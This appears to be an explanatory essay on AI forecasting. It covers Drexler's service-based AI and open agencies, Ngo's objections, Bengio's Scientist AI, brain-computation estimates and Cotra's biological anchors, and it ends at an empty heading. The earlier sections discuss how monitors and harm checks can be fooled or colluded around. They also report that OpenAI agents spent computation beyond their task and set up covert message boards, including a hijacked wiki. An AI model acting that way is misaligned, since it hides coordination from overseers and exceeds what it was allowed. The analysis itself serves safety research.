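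The councillors can choose between a cheap bridge and a handsome one, but they have to rely on other services to check the calculations about metal fatigue. If a design has a hidden flaw and each of ten reviewing services has a 50% chance of finding it, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand, provided their errors are independent. Ten copies of one model with the same blind spot would miss it half the time. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on how different the reviewers are.

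### Whether one agent would do better

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and published his objections in January 2019 as *Comments on CAIS*. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought more powerful services would be harder to make safe, and weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

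Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the comments. People would also have to specify what each part does, and networks that learn their own internal organisation were already outperforming ones that people had designed. If people no longer need to know what each part does, the lobes of a human brain could count as services too. Ngo added that most tasks draw on the same mental faculties, so putting those faculties in one system would probably be more efficient.

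Drexler answered that a single agent would have to perform the same subtasks as the services, so combining them in one system would hide the complexity without removing it. Human engineers already divide design work in roughly the way his scheme does. He also thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement learning was the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving.

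Language models have supported Ngo's view on efficiency. Companies now train one large model on general text and then adapt it to programming, translation or medical questions. Drexler has since conceded that this significantly weakens his argument about complexity, though he doesn't consider it decisive. He suggested in *AI Prospects* in 2025 that being a generalist was itself becoming a specialised role.

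A general model can do a limited job, so its breadth doesn't refute the idea of services. The loss of variety is a more serious problem, because if the designer and the reviewers are all versions of one model, the calculation for ten independent reviewers no longer applies.

Ngo also pointed out that humans, our only example of general intelligence, are agents with open-ended goals. Drexler replies in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that evolution is a poor guide to AI, because evolution removes organisms that fail, while training gradually adjusts one system and researchers can copy useful innovations from one system to another. He thinks AI development by default produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. This describes a chatbot well, but it leaves open how a system would behave if its role were to run a large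 project for months.

### Open agencies and the overseer

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler adapted his proposal to language models. People prompt generative models with their goals, and the models propose many plans, most of which are thrown away. Separate critics help people choose among the rest. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results. Drexler calls this an open agency. He stresses that it separates roles without limiting ability, so a very capable model could fill any or all of them. He accepts that a single agent may be better for driving a car, but recommends open agencies for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

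Something still has to coordinate the services. Ngo argued that an overseer able to combine services for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably training on very long tasks, so that it could carry out complex plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use the other services to achieve them. In the bridge project, a coordinator rewarded for opening the bridge on time would do better by picking reviewers that rarely object. The project could then end up with a dangerous design even if every reviewer was honest.

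A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a system can drift toward outcomes nobody wants even if all its parts are ethical, as companies of good people sometimes do. The commenter added that the goals of corporations and totalitarian regimes can be very hard to change, so splitting an AI into parts doesn't guarantee that people can redirect it.

Drexler replies that a group of rational agents need not behave like one agent. A customer can consult one service and then have a competing service check its answer for mistakes. He thinks deceptive cooperation between services is fragile and that developers can prevent it, for example by using components that have fixed behaviour and can't negotiate. But he also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he called for research into how services might unintentionally act together. His disagreement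 with his critics is therefore about how difficult it would be to prevent a collection of services from turning into an agent, since both sides accept that it can happen.

Prevention also costs money. One commenter estimated that having a group of models check each decision would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware as using one. Competition adds to the pressure from cost if, as Gwern argued, it pushes people out of the process. Ngo thought that once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company would have no reason to keep the executive and might tell a unified system to maximise shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

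Drexler nevertheless expects leaders to keep making the strategic decisions. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. Missile defence requires faster decisions than a person can make, but most strategies take months or years to carry out, so leaders have time to choose. This argument is convincing for a town council choosing a bridge, but less so for the thousands of smaller decisions made during construction, which together could determine whether the bridge is safe.

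Even if services work well, somebody may use them to build an open-ended agent. Drexler expects this, and wrote in 2019 that AGI would probably be built "unless actively prevented", since services able to build any system could also build AGI. He hopes that society will have powerful services first and can use them to monitor and contain the agents. Ngo doubted that the services' lead would last, because he expected unified agents to improve themselves more efficiently and eventually overtake them.

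Ngo thought that safety researchers should therefore concentrate on agents, although he was less confident about this. As an illustration, he noted that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. The argument depends on agents being far more dangerous than other AI and not much harder to make safe.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

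Drexler allows agents as long as their tasks are limited. Bengio and his colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a system called Scientist AI that isn't an agent. Its world model generates explanations of the available data and estimates how probable each one is. Its inference engine uses those explanations to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part receives a reward for what happens after the system answers.

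The town's bridge can illustrate the method. Years after it opens, the bridge starts to sag, and the world model proposes that either the foundations are settling or a joint is failing. It gives each explanation a probability of 50%. A sensor then shows that the sag varies with temperature, which has a probability of 0.2 if the foundations are to blame and 0.6 if the joint is. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a failing joint to

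(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The town asks whether the bridge will collapse within a year. If the chance is 2% with settling foundations and 20% with a failing joint, the inference engine calculates 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.155, or 15.5%. Using only the likelier explanation would ignore the remaining uncertainty. The sum is easy with two explanations, but a realistic problem has far too many to list, so the system would have to approximate the sum, and the approximation might be poor.

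Bengio and his colleagues use several methods to stop the system from becoming an agent. One is to use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. Training can then reward the system for explaining data well, but not for changing the world to make its answers come true.

Another proposal is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under conditions that may not hold. This could help when a forecast affects its own outcome, as in a bank run. If the system publishes a 10% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance remains 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the usual logarithmic penalty, where lower is better, averages 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast. A system trained on the results of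 its published forecasts would therefore score better by causing the collapse. If people ask only what would happen with the answer kept hidden, the answer can't affect the event it describes. The drawback is that people usually want to know what will happen when they do see the answer.

Scientist AI could help human scientists, and Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it to make research on superintelligent AI safer. It could also act as a check on agents. If an agent proposed to reopen the sagging bridge to lorries, a separate program could have Scientist AI estimate the probability of serious harm, and block the command if the estimate was above a limit set by people. The check wouldn't need a goal of its own, because it would block commands by a fixed rule.

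An agent might still search for a plan that the check wrongly approves. If the check misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Drexler's critics have a similar objection to Scientist AI itself. Somebody could write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to make money and then performs that action. Scientist AI would only be answering questions, but together with the program it would be an agent.

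Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. The announcement gave no date for a finished system and no test results, so it isn't evidence that Scientist AI can match the abilities of current language models.

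### Choosing experiments without preferring outcomes

Both proposals have to address Gwern's argument that intelligence involves choosing what to investigate. It may seem that a system must want something in order to pick experiments or write a multi-year plan.

A system can calculate how much information a single experiment would provide without caring which explanation is true or whether anyone performs the experiment. Before the sensor reading, the two explanations for the sagging bridge were equally likely, so settling the question required one bit of information. An ultrasound scan that identifies the right explanation nine times in ten would have provided 0.53 bits on average. Loading the bridge until it broke would have settled the question, providing the full bit.

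But a system that ranks experiments only by how much information they yield will recommend breaking the bridge. Somebody has to tell it that the bridge and the people on it matter, and it then has to rank outcomes. The town can supply that ranking for this question only, so the system still has no standing aim.

Research that takes years is a harder case. The most informative plan for a hundred experiments might begin by securing more money or making the project hard to cancel. A system that scores whole research programmes will rank such plans highly even if it never acts on them. The same applies to Drexler's planners, which is why he wants separate critics to examine their proposals. So a system can write long plans without a lasting preference for any outcome, but it has to rank outcomes to do so, and a bad ranking can produce a dangerous plan.

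The answer changes if developers train the system on how its projects turn out. That would teach it to bring about results, which is the kind of training that worries Ngo. Scientist AI avoids this by design, though it may be less capable as a result. Drexler accepts reinforcement learning for limited tasks, so his proposal is most vulnerable where the coordinator has to learn from long tasks.

### Systems of many models in 2026

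In the January 2026 Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, not as one inscrutable independent agent. This fits how companies use coding agents. A customer sets a task, the agent works on it with limited resources, and the job ends. But within the job, a single model often plans, acts and checks its own work, roles that Drexler wanted to keep separate. By his definitions, such a product is both a service and an agent.

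The Hugging Face attack is a harder test. The agents resembled services in design, since OpenAI gave each a bounded task and meant them to work alone. But they used a great deal of computation on the attack and on messages to each other through an unplanned message board, although Drexler had expected training for efficiency to discourage work outside the task. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has since admitted that its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as another covert message board.

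This is strong evidence that giving each agent a small task isn't enough, but weaker evidence against open agencies, because OpenAI's arrangement lacked most of an open agency's safeguards. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they could leave messages for each other, and none of them had the job of criticising the others' plans. The agents expected an automated check, which would have worked like a monitor in an open agency, but it didn't exist.

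## How much computation the human brain performs

Forecasts of capable AI based on biology begin by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, then estimate when computers will match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He recognised the obvious objection that a fast enough computer still needs the right software.

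Cotra instead used the figure to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model. Training runs a model many times, so a model that needs more computation to run also needs more to train. Her forecast draws on the estimates in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy.

"The brain's computation" can mean the operations a computer would need to simulate the brain's cells, or to do the same tasks by any method. A more detailed simulation needs far more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain as a network of neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that simulating the behaviour of its individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The number of operations needed to do the same tasks is what matters for AI, but nobody knows how to calculate the minimum. Carlsmith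 compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job is fairly well understood. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* he calculated the retina's work as

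1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The last step is to scale the retina estimate up to the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second, the equivalent of 10,000 retinas. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

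This method doesn't require anyone to know which details of a neuron matter, but it assumes that the vision programs do everything the retina does and that the rest of the brain works in much the same way. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of individual retinal cells, using roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. A million such cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, unless they could share much of the computation. Much of the gap may come from the difference between simulating the retina and performing its function, since the networks were trained to reproduce the retina's output in detail, while Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movement.

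### What Moravec predicted

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about biological forecasts, a fictional Moravec predicts in 1988 that supercomputers will perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and that strong AI should arrive around then. Yudkowsky notes that the supercomputer forecast was nearly right and puts the actual year at 2008.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembers the forecast differently. In the 1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a powerful enough machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer for AI was unlikely, so he estimated when an affordable machine would be fast enough. He recalls predicting "10 trillion ops in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030".

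The two accounts are compatible as forecasts of hardware, because the fastest supercomputers reach any given speed long before cheap machines do, but they imply very different dates for AI. Moravec's account is a recollection, but his reason for waiting for cheap machines is convincing. AI researchers had been stuck for decades with computers that did a million operations per second, however fast the best machines were. So 2010 was probably not his date for strong AI.

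Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware did well. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, about $10,000 bought a V100, a processor used for AI that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times what Moravec had expected for that money. Moravec had by then raised his target to 10¹⁴ operations per second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of that speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. This left some time for software to catch up, but Moravec still believed that growth in computing power determined how quickly intelligent machines would develop. So even if Yudkowsky gave the wrong date, his criticism of the method still applies.

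### Counting synapses

Another approach is to count events in the brain. A neuron signals to others by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass through junctions called synapses. Each spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate this effect with a single addition, so a simple estimate is

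FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* uses the higher number and assumes one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith uses ranges for all three quantities. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, but he thinks the average is between 0.1 and 1, mainly because spikes cost energy. In a 2003 study he relies on, Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings can give a higher average because they tend to pick up the most active cells. For the cost of each spike, Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP. The higher figure covers the way a synapse's effect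 rises and fades over several milliseconds, with some room for details he may have missed. The extremes are then

- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model of the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, even when no spikes arrive. The table shows how much computation several models of a neuron require.

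| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one neuron in detail | About 2 × 10¹⁰ | About 2 × 10²¹ |

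Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model probably includes more detail than the brain's tasks require, so his range remains 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expects learning, which changes the strength of synapses, to require no more computation than spiking. He also doubts that the brain's non-neuronal cells would add much. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy.

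The result depends heavily on counting computation only when a spike arrives. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. However, the method can also give a number that is far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what it can do. Counting by neuron may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, since about ten variables seem to capture most of the activity in some local networks of thousands of neurons.

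### Computation within dendrites

The simplest count treats dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals, as wires that carry those signals to the cell body. But dendrites can combine signals in more complicated ways than adding them up, and they can produce their own spikes. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

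Computation in the dendrites needn't add much to the total. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Now suppose it has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP operation. The branches use 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP, and the cell body uses another 20 to combine their results, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can then do more interesting things with only 11% more computation. Since dendrites divide like a tree, there can't be more of these operations than there are inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

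The limit is less reassuring if the model counts synapses only when they receive spikes. With 1,000 inputs each receiving one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and processing it takes one FLOP. Also calculating the state of 100 branches every millisecond could easily raise the total a hundredfold or more.

The evidence for a much higher figure comes from the study behind the last row of the table. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the neuron model, one hidden layer was enough. If every neuron in the brain needed the seven-layer network, the brain's total computation would be about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

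This result makes very high figures more plausible, but it is weak evidence that the brain's tasks require that much computation. The researchers thought that a smaller network might also work, and theirs had to predict individual spikes very precisely. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system can usefully perform. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a single living neuron can be taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple counts are too low. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

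### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith calls the synapse count and its refinements the mechanistic method. His functional method generalises Moravec's approach, which takes a part of the brain that does a job computers can already do, and scales up the computing power they need for it to the whole brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler made similar estimates from systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is sufficient to match the brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight because it is unclear whether the artificial systems do everything the corresponding part of the brain does, or whether that part resembles the rest of the brain.

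The limit method estimates the maximum amount of computation the brain could perform. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg's version of the calculation, which Carlsmith cites, gives about 2 × 10²² because it uses a lower minimum energy per bit. The method assumes that the brain's useful computation involves erasing bits, and the actual amount of computation could be far below the maximum.

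The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how much information moves around it. The research group AI Impacts estimated this movement at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections that signals cross each second. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS for each 10¹² FLOP/s. At the same ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in brains, and Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

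Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks with the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He is estimating how much computation would be enough, although people often describe 10¹⁵ as the amount the brain performs. Showing that an amount is enough is usually easier than showing that anything less would fail.

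Carlsmith's figures are based on conversations with more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another and may not represent the field. The underlying neuroscience also warrants caution. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

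A computer also needs memory and software, not just FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody had software that could use it to match a person.

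### Whether the brain's figure limits AI

Yudkowsky is confident that somebody who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one using less computation than a brain uses. His first argument is about speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. By a common rule in neuroscience, anything the brain does as quickly as recognising an object can involve at most 100 steps in sequence. A modern chip can perform about a billion steps in sequence every second. The chip can imitate parallel work by doing the operations one at a time, but slow parallel parts can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result.

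Working through steps in sequence can greatly reduce the number of operations a task requires. For example, a computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names with about 30 sequential comparisons, by repeatedly halving the list. A system with time for only one step would have to make a billion comparisons at once. If the brain often has to work this way, a computer could do the same tasks with far fewer operations, but nobody knows how often it does. Current AI models also perform huge numbers of operations in parallel, so they may gain much less from fast chips than the ideal program Yudkowsky has in mind.

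Yudkowsky's second argument is that the brain uses roughly half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Carlsmith cites a study that put the excess for synapses and cells between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times, so Yudkowsky's number is reasonable. But energy per operation is different from the number of operations, so a machine at the thermodynamic limit could do the brain's work on about 40 microwatts instead of 20 watts and, if it used the same algorithm, still perform the same number of operations. The argument is better evidence that evolution hasn't perfected the brain. Yudkowsky contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, a cellular enzyme that is close to 100% efficient but has existed for more than 1.5 billion years, while general intelligence is recent.

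Jacob Cannell argues on LessWrong that brains are close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. The thermodynamic minimum covers only the energy needed to erase a bit, but a working brain or chip also spends energy moving signals and keeping errors rare. If Cannell is right, future hardware is unlikely to do the brain's operations on a tiny fraction of the energy the brain uses, and running a brain-sized AI will remain fairly expensive.

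That still wouldn't show that an AI needs as many operations as a brain, because efficient hardware can run a wasteful algorithm. The brain's figure is a lower limit only if its algorithms are also close to the best possible. Christiano expected this to be true of at least some tasks that use most of the brain's resources, a claim Carlsmith didn't investigate. If Christiano is right, an AI that matched people at everything would need about as much computation as the brain uses. Yudkowsky's view implies that it could need much less, and that a good enough idea could make such an AI possible on existing hardware.

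Neither view determines how much computation researchers will need with the methods they have. The first system to match people could be much less efficient than a brain, so Cotra assumed it would need about ten times as much computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

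## How Bio Anchors estimates the compute needed

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, Cotra was asking in which year the computation required to train a "transformative model" might "become attainable for an AI development project".

A transformative model is a single trained model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra defined this effect more exactly as the economy growing ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her question doesn't cover the possibility that several specialised models might together have the same effect before anyone could afford a single general one. It also leaves out the possibility that a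 project that could pay for the computation might still lack suitable data or training environments.

Cotra first estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms, if researchers had two to five years to design the training run. She needed a fixed year because researchers' methods change, unlike the brain's computation. She then lowered the requirement for later years to account for better algorithms. If training would take 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods and those methods became ten times more efficient, the requirement would fall to 10³³ FLOP.

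Nobody can check the 2020 figure directly, because any transformative model will use later algorithms. But keeping the two estimates separate makes errors easier to find. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra was close on spending and computer prices but far too low on algorithmic progress.

### The lifetime anchor

The simplest of Cotra's estimates treats growing up as training. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs

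10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that a transformative model could be so cheap to train, and she raised the estimate in two steps.

Cotra began by multiplying this estimate by 1,000, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", which gave a median of 10²⁷. Her main reason was that AI models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read. OpenAI's Dota program trained on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000. Cotra also cited Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human designs tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use while running, but 1,000 to 100,000 times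 worse in what they cost to make. Training a model is more like making something than running it. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn.

She also lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have trained a transformative model if it took so little. She gave no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she made smaller reductions for larger amounts, and she left amounts above that range unchanged. At the 2020 price of about a dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost $10 billion. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

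The thousandfold increase is about the right size given what Cotra knew. A model ten times as large as the brain, trained on 100 lifetimes of data as GPT-3 was, would use 1,000 times the computation of one human lifetime. Later evidence also supports raising the estimate, since Google's PaLM used 2.5 times the original 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and did not transform the economy. But the anchor was based on the idea that AI might learn about as efficiently as a child, and the evidence that models need 100 lifetimes of data suggests that this is wrong. After the increase, much of the estimate is based on the performance of existing models rather than on biology.

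The argument from affordability is convincing below 10²³ FLOP, because developers had already trained models with that much compute. It is weaker above that. AlphaStar was the largest training run of 2019, so nobody had tried the larger amounts, and a company would spend $10 billion on one run only if it had good reason to expect success. These amounts might therefore have been enough without anyone knowing. Cotra allowed for this by only partly reducing the probability she gave them, which shifted the median by just one order of magnitude.

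### Model size and training data

Cotra put most weight on three "neural network" anchors. These use the brain to estimate how large a transformative model would be, then use experience with existing models to estimate how much data it would take to train one of that size. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of training samples.

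A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. She explained to Filan that a transformative model might need ten times less compute because it needn't do everything a brain does, but that the things people design tend to be about a hundred times worse than what evolution produces. For example, eyes are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make and have more pixels.

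To estimate the number of parameters from F, Cotra considered how often a model uses each one. In typical networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations per input. She expected the model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, partly because people read about four words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

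Larger models need more data. Cotra assumed that the number of samples needed is KP^0.8, where P is the number of parameters and K is a constant, so doubling the parameters raises the number of samples by about 74%. In a worked example, she set K at 1,700.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much data it takes, in subjective seconds, to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a language model predicting the next word, the horizon is about a second or less, because the training procedure can immediately compare the prediction with the actual word. If a model runs a company, a small change to its parameters might make it slightly better at choosing which products to develop, but the difference might not show up in profits for three years, or about 10⁸ subjective seconds. If both models were the same size and needed the same number of samples,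 training the company-running model would take about 10⁸ times as much computation.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play well with a horizon of around two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy. A customer service call may last several minutes, but a model can usually choose a good reply without looking ahead to its end.

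Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long horizon has roughly these steps:

1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.
2. The standard training procedure learns far less efficiently, and decades of use haven't improved it dramatically.
3. Researchers would therefore use it to find a model that has its own, better way of learning.
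4. Evolution seems to have improved animals' ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years.
5. It might therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two models is the better learner.

The fourth step supports the conclusion only weakly. Evolution selects animals through reproduction, so selecting for better learning took a generation, even when the difference in learning was apparent much sooner. Developers can test in an hour whether a model learns a new game.

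Cotra gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can reward behaviour that they expect to have good results later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning and combine these steps to make a long decision. Some skills carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any in its training data. Some valuable tasks are also short, such as deciding whether to invest in a new company.

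A model will probably have to learn skills with many different horizons, so the average horizon depends on how much of the training goes to the long ones. If one sample in 10,000 lasts 10,000 seconds and the rest last one second, the average is about two seconds. If one sample in 100 is that long, the average is about 100 seconds.

Cotra also tried a model in which most of the data goes to one-second skills, most of what is left to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If "most" means 80% at each stage, the average horizon is about 15 minutes, but at only 20% it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody in 2020 had a good way to choose between these estimates.

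She therefore split the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000:

- Short: from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium: from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long: from 12 days to about 32 years, with a median of one year.

Cotra pictured one form of long-horizon training as a population of agents that compete and cooperate for rewards in simulated worlds, with each episode lasting several subjective years. Ngo worries about this kind of training. If transformative AI needs it, the AI will probably arrive later but be more agentic.

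### A medium-horizon calculation

With Cotra's central values, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples

The median medium horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so training takes

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median for the medium horizon is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of this. The difference may arise because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just central values, and the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. A factor of seven is also small compared with the other uncertainties. At 2020 prices, even the lower figure would have cost $300,000 trillion, a few thousand times the world's annual output. No project could afford that until computers and algorithms became far more efficient.

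Cotra's median estimates of training compute are 10³¹ FLOP for the short horizon and 10³⁸ FLOP for the long horizon. Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² and 10³⁷, probably because of rounding. The median horizon grows 1,000 times from short to medium and again from medium to long, so the long-horizon estimate should be a million times the short-horizon one. That would put the two estimates at about 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, which could round up or down.

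The formula estimates the number of operations but not how long training would take. Developers can process many samples at the same time, but they have to update the model one step after another. With a horizon of one subjective year, even 1,000 updates would take 1,000 years at human speed. Cotra expected that a long-horizon model would have to process thousands of inputs per second for training to finish in a reasonable time.

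### More data per parameter

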